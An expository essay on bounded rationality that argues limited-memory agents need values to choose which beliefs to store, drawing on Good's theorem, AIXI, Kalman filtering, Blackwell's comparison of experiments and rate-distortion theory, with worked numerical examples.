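# Why a bounded agent may need values to guide which beliefs it stores, updates and remembers

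## What is the argument that limited agents need values to form beliefs?

A robot that spends months in one building takes in far more than it can keep. In *BetaMem* (2026), a paper on memory for such machines, the robot can record a colour image, a depth reading, sound, its own position and its latest action at each moment. Its storage is limited, as are the computation and time it can use to answer a question from memory. The robot must therefore discard most of what it records, without being able to tell from a recording whether somebody will later need it to find out, for example, whether the stove was on at noon, where the reading glasses lay on Tuesday or how many tiles the hallway has.

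People are in much the same position, and so is any agent whose memory is small compared with its world. Bounded rationality is the study of how such agents do and should think. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) defines it as the rationality of "decision makers of limited abilities". One argument in this field is that a bounded agent's values must help determine which beliefs it stores, how it revises them and which it discards. Values here are whatever the agent cares about, moral or not. The conclusion is contentious because it conflicts with the common view that beliefs depend on evidence and not on what the agent wants.

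A credence is the probability an agent gives to a proposition, and evidence is whatever the agent observes that bears on that proposition. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the standard model, in which a rational agent has credences and a utility function and chooses the act with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by the agent's credence in it.

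Bayesian updating is the model's rule for changing credences. Suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.5 to the front door being locked, and then hears a click. It would hear that click 80% of the time if someone had locked the door and 20% of the time if nobody had. Its new credence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The calculation doesn't include utility, so a robot that guards the house and a robot that waters the plants both arrive at 0.8 from the same evidence. The calculation is value-free in the sense that evidence and logic determine the result, whatever the agent wants.

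The calculation starts late, though. It works only if the robot already has a credence about the door, has somewhere to put the new figure and can find that figure again tonight. Storing a belief means giving the question a place in memory at all. Updating means changing what is there when evidence arrives. Retaining and recalling mean keeping the belief through later changes and bringing it back into use. *BetaMem* has a compact notation for most of this,

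$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, o_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory state (what the agent carries from one moment to the next), $o_t$ is the new observation and $U$ is the update rule. For a bounded agent $M_t$ can take only finitely many values. The paper's designers choose $U$ together with a policy for keeping source recordings and a policy for retrieval, and they score the whole by the quality of the answers it gives to future questions. Experience may teach the robot which questions to expect. That answering those questions is what counts is not something it could learn from its camera.

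### The argument in steps

1. A bounded agent has finite capacity: it can store, look up and work through only so much.
2. Its evidence supports more beliefs than that capacity admits.
3. So some rule selects which beliefs the agent holds.
4. Evidence bears on how likely a proposition is. It does not settle whether the proposition is worth a place.
5. So the rule must take its priority from somewhere other than the evidence.
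6. The priority that serves the agent best is the one its own values supply.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, called an agent's finite capacity the "finitary predicament", and observed that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still be in it. Logic alone ensures that such an agent could support more beliefs than it can store, because any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime.

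In step 3, a rule is whatever in fact does the selecting. Overwriting the oldest recording and keeping a random tenth of recordings both count as rules. The agent doesn't have to consult the rule. Cherniak pointed out that an agent cannot reason its way to every choice of what to reason about, since those choices would themselves require reasoning. Habit, or design by natural selection, has to determine many of them.

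The argument depends mostly on step 4. Cherniak imagined a reasoner who starts from a belief p and deduces "p and p", then "p and p, and p", and so on. Each new sentence is as probable as p, so the evidence supports them all equally well, but a memory full of them is useless. High credence is therefore not enough to justify storing a belief. Gilbert Harman's clutter principle, a rule against filling one's mind with trivialities, starts from a similar thought. A belief can also be worth storing at low credence, since a 2% credence in a gas leak is more worth remembering than near-certainty about the hallway tiles.

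Logic helps set the priority, so step 4 should be read as a claim that evidence and logic leave the priority incomplete. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that which items belong together in memory "is not an objective matter", because it depends on the searches a creature makes most often, and those depend on its goals and its other beliefs. If p and q together imply r, an agent should file p and q together to the extent that discovering r is useful to it. But he made an exception for contradictions. Conflicting beliefs are relevant to one another whatever the agent wants, since anything that counts as having beliefs must keep them minimally consistent.

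Step 5 leaves several candidates open, among them recency, surprise, frequency of use and the wishes of whoever built the agent. The argument for the agent's own values is that a missing belief causes harm by affecting what the agent does. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in programs built on language models, contrasts a medical triage agent, for which a missed allergy record could be life-threatening, with a casual recipe recommender. It makes sense for the triage agent to use far more storage and accept much longer delays to recall accurately. Doyle described a similar general method of estimating how much a decision would improve if the agent filled a particular gap in its information, then filling the gaps with the largest expected gains. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes memory management itself as "goal-directed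 behavior under bounded resources".

Step 6 has content because the best memory differs from agent to agent. Without that difference, the step might seem trivial, since if "best" means best by the agent's own values, those values pick out the best rule by definition. Even with the same sensors, evidence and storage, the guard robot and the plant robot should end up holding different beliefs. "Keep the newest" gives both of them the same memory, so it fails at least one of them unless one memory happens to suit both. The six steps don't establish how badly it fails.

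Kant raised the more practical objection that it is absurd to demand proof that an enquiry will be useful before beginning it, since nobody can have any idea of its use until it is over. If he was right, values could not guide selection even where they should. Cherniak replied that people do form such ideas, for instance when they judge whether a field bears on their current project, and that the agent only has to do better than chance. This reply seems right, but it means that the argument recommends setting priorities by estimated usefulness, and the estimates will sometimes be wrong.

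### Storage, retrieval and computing time

"Capacity" in step 1 covers several limits, and the argument changes somewhat depending on which one constrains the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that computer scientists measure two of them separately: the number of elementary steps a procedure takes and the memory space it uses. A third limit is on retrieval, which means finding what is already in memory.

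On the standard model, beliefs quickly fill up storage. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions. Without further assumptions, its designer must store a probability for every complete combination of true and false, which means $2^{50}$ probabilities, or more than a quadrillion. Assumptions about the world can shrink such numbers drastically. For example, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories of ten moments with 100 possible states at each, but if each state depends only on the one before it, fewer than a million stored probabilities are enough. Where the simplifying assumption is true, this compression somewhat reduces the need to choose which beliefs to store, without appealing to values, but storage is still finite.

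For people, short-term memory may be a more important limit than storage. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains around $10^9$ bits, roughly 125 megabytes, and speculated that the brain's hardware capacity is much larger. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, made a rough count of three million items, over two million of them memories of particular episodes. Cherniak (1983) reported that psychologists generally treat long-term memory as having no practical ceiling, but put short-term memory, where reasoning happens, at about six items. On this model, a belief has to pass through short-term memory before it can affect what a person does.

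Cherniak's example is a man called Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand is burning. Smith holds the match near the opening of a fuel tank to see whether the tank is empty. He has filed the match under illumination and the danger under ignition, and he never connects the two. A larger memory would not have saved him, and Cherniak remarked that remembering everything makes it harder to find the relevant belief.

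Recalling one thing can also make another harder to recall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod in which people learned 20 facts about a fictional island. Those who then practised ten of the facts remembered the other ten worse than people who had practised none. So when retrieval is limited, an agent may hold two beliefs and still have to settle which of them will be easy to recall.

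Cherniak's best-known example concerns limits on computing time. Suppose an agent checks whether its beliefs are consistent using a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table has $2^n$ lines for $n$ logically independent propositions. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Running for 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than $2 \times 10^{41}$ lines, too few to finish a table for 138 propositions, which has more than $3 \times 10^{41}$.

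The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the version with 140 beliefs and describes the total, about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$, as the number of pairs to check. This is a mistake, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs and the larger number is the number of lines in the truth table. Checking only pairs can miss contradictions. For example, "if it rains, the dam will break", "it is raining" and "the dam will not break" are compatible two at a time but contradictory together.

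The example shows that 140 independent beliefs, a tiny fraction of what any adult holds, are already too many to check exhaustively for contradictions. A truth table is a crude test, and better procedures settle many large practical cases quickly, though nobody knows one that is fast in every case. An agent that cannot check everything has to choose what to check and when to stop. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) proposes making that choice by weighing expected benefits against expected losses. Knowledge of what the user values guides the inference, and the system compares the gain from further computation with the loss from acting on a partial result.

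### Three conclusions of different strength

Readers who accept all six steps can still disagree about how much follows from them, because discussions of the argument tend to conflate weak conclusions with much stronger ones.

The selection claim is the weakest. It holds that values should help decide which questions a bounded agent has beliefs about. The six steps, if they succeed, support this claim directly, and it is compatible with entirely value-free updating. The guard robot tracks the door because it cares about burglars, but when it hears the click, it updates its credence to 0.8 as any other agent would. A chemist may choose a topic out of ambition and still report the results honestly.

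The updating claim is stronger. It is that the best update rule for a bounded agent depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose, even on a question it already tracks. This does not follow from the selection claim, because it requires showing that limited memory interferes with updating itself. The door example suggests how that might happen. If the robot's memory has room only for "locked" or "unlocked", it cannot store a probability such as 0.8. Its update rule must set how much evidence is enough to switch from one to the other, and a robot that would lose more in a burglary might do better with a different threshold. The example does not prove the claim, which depends on formal models of agents with few memory states.

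Doyle noted that some rules for adopting and abandoning assumptions can be read as preferences over the agent's own mental states. But he acknowledged that some of these rules can also be read as statements of extremely high probability, which would make them value-free.

The strongest claim, inseparability, is that a bounded agent does not divide into a part that believes and a part that values. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, an online dialogue about the limits of expected utility theory, one participant suggests that "values and beliefs are the same type", so that every change of belief is also a change of value, though often one too small to show in behaviour. The other largely agrees, but still expects it to be meaningful for some purposes to talk about beliefs and values separately. Both describe much of the exchange as speculation.

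Proving the updating claim would not prove that beliefs and values are inseparable. An engineer can write down a utility function, work out the best update rule for it and install that rule in a machine. The rule depends on the payoffs, but the engineer can still distinguish the utility function from the memory states. Defending inseparability requires showing that no such division correctly describes how a bounded agent works. That is a claim about how the agent is made up, rather than about which rule would serve it best.

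## How do theories of unlimited agents avoid the question?

Most formal theories of rational belief contain no rule for what an agent should keep, because they describe agents that never lose anything by keeping more. Depending on the theory, the agent stores either its whole history or a summary containing everything it could ever need. The same storage policy is then best whatever the agent wants, so there is no need for step 5 of the argument, the search for a source of priorities.

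### Free evidence

Bayesian updating does not allow for forgetting. An agent that is certain of something remains certain of it after updating on further evidence. An ideal Bayesian would therefore still know what they had for dinner on every day of their life, to use an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer questioned why an agent should want more evidence, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). A racehorse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why a gambler should prefer the one based on more evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that making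 a free observation before a decision never lowers the decision's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

Suppose an action pays 1 if a hypothesis H is true and loses 1 if it is false, while doing nothing pays 0. The agent's credence in H is 0.5, so acting has an expected utility of 0, no better than doing nothing. Now add a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Half the time the result will favour H. The agent's credence then rises to 0.8, and acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The other half of the time its credence falls to 0.2, acting is worth −0.6, and the agent does nothing. Before the test, the expected utility of testing first is therefore

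$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

Good's proof generalises this. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation. The contribution that result $k$ makes to the expected utility of act $j$ is

$$g(k,j) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, and an agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. The theorem is the inequality

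$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

The inequality holds because an agent that looks at the result can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the left-hand side to a government that gives each American state the tax regime best for that state. Total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime.

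The inequality holds for any utilities $u_{ij}$, so the guard robot and the plant robot can follow the same policy of taking all free evidence. Good justifies this policy by its usefulness, but an agent can adopt it without knowing its own utilities.

So far the proof covers gathering evidence, but Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good replied that an agent's stock of evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is one more observation. Torsell quotes him as saying that the theorem justifies consulting it "provided that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow stress that evidence is "free" only if it takes no time and uses up no opportunities, as well as costing no money. When a bounded agent stores something in memory, it gives up the chance to store something else in that place, so very little of what it stores is free in this sense.

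If the test in the example costs $c$, testing first is worth $0.3 - c$, so the agent should decide without the test if it costs more than 0.3. This threshold scales with the stakes, so an agent that stands to gain or lose 10 should accept a cost of up to 3 for the same test. When evidence is costly, payoffs affect whether the agent should gather it, store it or look it up, but not the resulting credence, which is 0.8 after a favourable test at either level of stakes. Adding costs to Good's framework therefore supports the selection claim, but not yet the updating claim.

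In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Some of these requirements can be relaxed. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain exactly what it has learned. Skyrms went further, showing that the agent need only trust its future credences, meaning that it would adopt them now if it knew what they would be. But an agent that expects to forget or garble its evidence cannot trust its future credences in this way, and Ahmed and Salow report that Geanakoplos identified forgetfulness as one of the imperfections that make the theorem fail.

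Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample depends on limited eyesight. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows its position to three neighbouring numbers, the true one and one on each side. If the true number is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so the viewer becomes about 67% confident that the number is even, willingly pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and loses. If the true number is even, the viewer buys the opposite bet and also loses. Someone who knows all this in advance should refuse to look, even though looking is free. The example assumes that the viewer cannot work out the hand's position by considering what their own evidence is. This assumption is contested, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it is not obviously false. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* offers a more ordinary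 case, a reader who would rather not know the villain's name before starting a crime novel.

### Every hypothesis at once

Good's theorem assumes a list of hypotheses and the agent's initial credences in them. Choosing that list is a problem for a bounded agent. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, removes the choice by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces the idea back to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the data, and combines it with Occam's preference for simple theories.

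Let $x$ be everything the agent has observed so far, written as a string of symbols. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives that string some probability $\nu(x)$. The agent's own probability for it is a weighted sum,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To predict whether the next symbol will be $a$, the agent divides $\xi(xa)$ by $\xi(x)$. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose influence, but the agent drops none of them unless the data rule it out entirely. It also needs all of $x$, because some program's next prediction may depend on any part of it.

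The predictions are very good. If a deterministic process generates the observations and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, then the probabilities the agent gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most $1{,}000 \times \ln 2$, or about 693, over the whole infinite future. The agent's values play no part until it acts on a prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with a patient who has a 10% chance of cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. Treating therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and not treating an expected loss of 0.1 (the paper misprints this as 0.01, which doesn't alter the advice), so the doctor should treat. Different losses might change the advice, but not the 10% probability.

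Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends the theory to an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write its mixture as

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

Here $a_{<t}$ is the list of actions before time $t$, and $e_{<t}$ is the list of percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. The double bar means "given these actions", and the usual choice for the starting weight $w_\nu$ is again $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, discounting later rewards. The policy takes the complete history as its input. Rewards affect the weights only as data, as observations do, and the discount rate does not affect the weights, so a patient AIXI and an impatient one with the same history have the same beliefs about which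 environment they are in.

$K$ still depends on an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on its language, which is set by the universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) chosen as the reference machine. For any string, there is some machine on which a one-bit program prints it. The choice has a limited effect on prediction, because changing machines adds to $K$ at most the length of a translation program, which is a constant, and so changes the bound on errors only by a constant.

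AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left-hand button, there is a choice of reference machine that makes AIXI stick to it. This machine gives AIXI a prior with great weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once it departs. AIXI then departs only if it expects almost no reward from carrying on. Since it never tries the other button, it never learns that departing would not end its rewards, and the weight on that environment stays at about 99% in a typical construction. In a game that rewards correct predictions of bits, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can relieve the problem, for example by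 having the agent sometimes act on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs.

AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine is a serious weakness, but it concerns the agent's starting beliefs. Every universal machine gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so the agent never has to decide which ones to leave out.

### A summary that serves every goal

An agent does not always need its whole history. Suppose the world is in one of several hidden states, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and each observation gives partial information about the state. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's posterior $b_t(s)$ is its credence, after everything it has seen up to time $t$, that the state is $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new posterior is

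$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s),$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum carries the old credences forward through the action, and the factor in front corrects them for the observation.

The right-hand side contains the old posterior, the latest action and the latest observation, but no earlier observations. The agent can discard earlier observations because, given $b_t$, they make no difference to the probability of any future state or observation, whatever the agent goes on to do. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The formula contains no rewards either. For every reward function that depends only on states and actions, the best plan from here on depends on the history only through $b_t$.

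In a simple case, nobody touches the door's lock while the robot tests it eleven times, each test is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent. Each "locked" result quadruples the odds that the door is locked, and each "unlocked" result divides them by 4. If the robot started at even odds, seven "locked" and four "unlocked" results leave it at 64 to 1, a credence of about 0.985, regardless of their order. The guard robot and the plant robot can both discard the eleven readings and keep only that credence.

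A skeptic could cite this result as evidence that memory doesn't need values, because the agent forgets almost everything without losing anything it needs or consulting its goals. But the summary may hold more than a particular agent needs. The plant robot, for example, may have no use for any figure about the door. The posterior is safe to keep because it serves all goals at once, and an agent with unlimited storage has no reason to look for anything smaller.

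Control engineering has a striking special case. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the state changes linearly, disturbances and sensor errors follow normal distributions, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control efforts. Let $x_t$ be the number of degrees by which a greenhouse is above its target temperature, $u_t$ the heating or cooling the plant robot applies, $w_t$ the effect of draughts and $y_t$ a thermometer reading with error $v_t$:

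$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t, \qquad \text{cost} = q\,x_t^2 + r\,u_t^2.$$

The robot estimates the temperature with a Kalman filter, a procedure Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 that computes the mean and variance of the posterior. If draughts and thermometer errors both have a variance of 1, the filter settles into moving the predicted temperature 61.8% of the way towards each reading. The robot then corrects a fraction of the estimated deviation. When deviations and fuel have equal weights ($q = r = 1$), the best fraction is also 61.8%. If the weight on fuel rises to 100 ($r = 100$), the best fraction drops to about 9.5%. The filter still moves its estimate by 61.8%, because $q$ and $r$ do not appear in its equations.

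This is the separation principle. An engineer can design the best estimator without knowing the costs, design the best controller as if the state were visible, and connect the two. It works because the expected squared deviation splits into two parts,

$$E[x_t^2] = \hat{x}_t^2 + \sigma_t^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of its error. Heating moves the greenhouse by a known amount, so it changes $\hat{x}_t$ and leaves $\sigma_t^2$ alone. If the robot also tracks humidity, the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in temperature and in humidity together. The engineer never has to trade accuracy about one against accuracy about the other, and so never has to ask which matters more.

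In most other problems, the two designs are harder to separate. An agent may act to learn something, as when the robot goes to the door to try the handle, and the value of doing so depends on the agent's payoffs. Even then, the formula for the posterior does not include rewards.

### Conclusions without calculation

All the results so far also assume that the agent immediately sees everything its beliefs imply, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The laws of probability require this, since under them every logical truth has a probability of 1 and no consequence is less probable than the claim it follows from. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how demanding this is with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, so an agent that obeyed the laws of probability would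 win the money. Two such agents would also agree on the result of a chess game before the first move, since either one side can force a win or both can force a draw.

An unlimited agent has no use for calculation, so it never has to decide which calculations to do. If thinking did change its beliefs, but without using time or other resources, Skyrms's version of Good's theorem would apply, and the agent should think everything through before acting. That version applies even without outside observation, as long as the agent trusts the credences it will have after thinking.

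Logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does not assume logical omniscience, and it is computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a theorem prover slowly lists what it has proved. The procedure works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, its price is the procedure's current probability for the statement, and the traders are simple computer programs. The procedure sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If prices persistently undervalued some easily recognised family of theorems, a trader could profit by buying shares in them. Prices in that family therefore rise towards 1, often long before the theorem prover reaches the proofs.

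The prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, but they may take a very long time to approach it, and no program can calculate, for each statement, a day by which its price will have settled. Such a program would provide a mechanical way to tell provable statements of arithmetic from refutable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible. The market also needs unlimited memory, because the lists of traders, prices and proved theorems grow every day. A share's payoff depends only on whether a statement is true, and how urgently anyone needs the answer has no effect on when its price settles.

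### Where the results fail when memory or time has a price

Good's proof relies on an agent being no worse off if it looks at the evidence and then chooses the same act it would have chosen without looking. This holds if looking doesn't reduce its payoff. If looking reduces its payoff by $c$, the agent ends up worse off by $c$, and the proof fails. Whether better choices after other results make up for this loss depends on the payoffs. The same is true of consulting stored evidence, so the theorem no longer gives one policy for all agents.

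Solomonoff induction and AIXI both require a sum over all hypotheses, which no agent can finish in finite time, and AIXI's policy is not computable at all. Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward by listing what AIXI would do for the first $k$ steps and ignoring the rest. Even with only four possible percepts at each step, there are more than a trillion sequences of 20 percepts for such a table to cover. The required $k$ also depends on the discount rate, so a more patient agent needs a larger table. In this construction, an agent's values, through its discount rate, help determine what it stores once its storage is finite.

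The posterior is no longer a safe summary of the evidence when the agent has to store it in limited memory. After eleven tests of the door, the robot could have any of twelve credences, and each further test adds another possibility. An agent with finitely many memory states must eventually use one state for several posteriors. This is harmless if the same act is best for all of them, which depends on the payoffs.

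Separation fails in a similar way, because it assumes that the controller receives the exact estimate. If the plant robot can store only a few digits for temperature and humidity together, each extra digit for one must come from the other. How it should divide them now depends partly on the cost weights, which the Kalman filter could ignore.

A bounded agent cannot be logically omniscient, because drawing conclusions takes time. Logical induction allows for this, but its guarantees describe the probabilities it assigns to statements as time goes to infinity. An agent with a deadline has to decide which statements to work on first, and the theory includes no payoffs to guide that choice.

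## Why does limited memory make what to keep depend on what matters?

Suppose an agent sees two independent random bits today, X and Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can store only one bit until tomorrow, when it must guess both. Agent A earns 10 points for guessing X correctly and 1 for Y. Agent B's rewards are reversed.

If A keeps X, it is sure to get X right and has an even chance of getting Y right, so it expects 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. If it keeps Y, it expects 5 + 1 = 6. B expects 6 from keeping X and 10.5 from keeping Y. So A should keep X and B should keep Y, even though they have the same evidence and the same storage.

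No other use of the bit would give A a higher average. One bit lets it choose between only two pairs of guesses tomorrow, so it can get both X and Y right in at most two of the four equally likely cases. In the other two, it gets at most one right, which is worth at most 10. Its average is therefore at most (11 + 11 + 10 + 10)/4 = 10.5.

With two bits of memory, both agents keep everything and earn 11. Neither needs to consult its payoffs to decide what to keep, because the same memory is best for both. The best choice differs between them only when they have too little memory to keep everything.

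The example also shows how much a value-free rule can harm an agent. If Y arrives after X, "keep the newest" gives B its best result but leaves A with 4.5 less, out of a possible 11, than keeping X would. Choosing at random which bit to keep gives each agent 8.25 on average. More generally, an agent that earns $a$ for X and $b$ for Y gains $(a-b)/2$ by keeping X rather than Y, so the choice matters more as the difference between $a$ and $b$ grows.

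The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that X and Y are independent. If Y equalled X 90% of the time, A would expect 10.9 from keeping X and 10 from keeping Y, a difference of only 0.9. An agent in a very regular world therefore loses little by ignoring its values when choosing what to keep, because it can reconstruct most of what it drops from what it keeps.

Tomorrow, A will be certain about X and have a credence of 0.5 that Y is 1, while B will be certain about Y and undecided about X. Each will have the credences that its remaining evidence supports, so the example favours the selection claim but not the updating claim.

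### Which memories evidence can rank

Good's theorem compares making a free observation with making none. The statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) addresses the more general question of when one source of information is better than another. Its answer also applies to an agent's memory, which tomorrow will be the agent's only source of information about today.

A source can be written as a matrix $\kappa$ with a column for each possible state of the world. The column lists the probability of each output in that state. A source $\kappa_1$ is a garbling of $\kappa_2$ if

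$$\kappa_1 = \lambda\,\kappa_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a matrix of probabilities that turns outputs of $\kappa_2$ into outputs of $\kappa_1$. In other words, somebody who had only the outputs of $\kappa_2$ could imitate $\kappa_1$ by processing them, perhaps with some added randomness, without looking at the world again. A blurred photocopy is a garbling of the original.

By Blackwell's theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and initial credences, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The theorem assumes that the agent makes the best use of whatever it receives.

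*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an easy proof of one direction. An agent with $\kappa_2$ can itself garble the output and then act as it would have with $\kappa_1$, so it never needs to do worse.

The converse is harder to prove. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists another equivalent condition that helps explain it: every strategy available with the garbled source is also available with the original. A strategy is a table of how likely the agent is to take each act in each state. The strategies available with a given source form a convex set, since an agent can mix any two by tossing a coin. If $\kappa_1$ allows a strategy outside the set for $\kappa_2$, a flat surface separates that strategy from the set. This surface is defined by one number for each combination of act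 and state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that these numbers give a decision problem in which an agent does strictly better with $\kappa_1$. So whenever $\kappa_1$ is not a garbling of $\kappa_2$, some utility function favours $\kappa_1$.

X carries no information about Y, so an agent cannot turn a stored X into a bit that matches Y more than half the time. The same holds with X and Y swapped. Neither "keep X" nor "keep Y" is therefore a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem some agents must do better with X and others with Y. A and B are examples.

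The agent could also use its one bit to record something about the pair, such as whether both are 1. It might do this if its reward depends on both X and Y. For example, agent C earns 1 for correctly reporting whether X and Y are both 1, and agent D earns 1 for correctly reporting whether they are equal.

| What the bit records | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **10.5** | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
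| Y | 6 | **10.5** | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Whether both are 1 | 8.25 | 8.25 | **1** | 0.75 |
| Whether they are equal | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.75 | **1** |

Each memory is the best one for a different agent. There are seven ways to sort the four possible pairs into two groups, and none of the seven is a garbling of another. One sorting is a garbling of another only if the agent can work out a pair's group in the first from its group in the second, which requires the two sortings to be the same apart from their labels. The same holds for any number of memory states, as long as both sortings use all of them and any difference between cases could matter to some agent.

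All seven memories are better than an empty one and worse than a record of both bits. Each becomes worse if it sometimes flips its stored bit at random. So an agent can conclude from evidence and logic alone that it should fill its available memory and protect it from errors, but not what it should store there.

They can also rule out some contents. A record of random static from the guard robot's camera is a garbling of every other memory, because the robot could produce equally useful static by tossing coins. An agent can delete the record without consulting its values, unless it cares about the static itself.

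Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when the world has only two possible states, the comparison can be stated in terms of two kinds of error. An example from Rauh and colleagues can be described with two door sensors. The first always recognises a locked door but recognises an unlocked one only 90% of the time, and the second has these rates swapped. If both states are equally likely, and acting correctly has a payoff of 2 when the door is unlocked and 1 when it is locked, the first sensor is worth 1.4 and the second 1.45. Swapping the payoffs reverses the ranking.

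### More information can be worth less

An agent can't always avoid consulting its payoffs by keeping whatever contains the most information. Information is usually measured as mutual information, the average number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A garbling never has more mutual information with the world than the original, but one source can have more than another and still be worse for some agents.

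Agent C, for example, does better with a record of whether X and Y are both 1 than with a record of X, even though the record of X contains more information about the pair. The record of X contains one bit, while the other contains only 0.81 bits because the answer is usually no. The number of bits also doesn't distinguish a record of X from a record of Y, since each contains one bit.

Rauh and colleagues construct a more surprising case, in which the world has three possible states and an agent can look at one of two signals. In one state the agent earns nothing whatever it does, and in each of the others one of its two acts earns 1. One signal has about 0.66 bits of information about the state and the other about 0.31 (these figures correct an arithmetic slip in the paper that doesn't affect the comparison). Yet the agent expects to earn only 3/8 with the more informative signal and 1/2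 with the less informative one. Much of the extra information is about whether the world is in the state where the agent's choice makes no difference.

### How many bits an acceptable loss requires

Blackwell's theorem doesn't take into account how much storage each source needs. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1950s to study imperfect compression, does. Let $S$ be what the agent saw and $Z$ what it remembers. A loss function $d(s,z)$ measures how bad it is to have $z$ in place of $s$. The rate-distortion function is

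$$R(D) = \min_{Z}\, I(S;Z) \quad \text{such that} \quad E[d(S,Z)] \leq D,$$

where $I(S;Z)$ is the mutual information between $S$ and $Z$. It gives the fewest bits that hold the expected loss to $D$. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, note that the inverse function is sometimes more convenient: it gives the smallest expected loss for a fixed number of bits.

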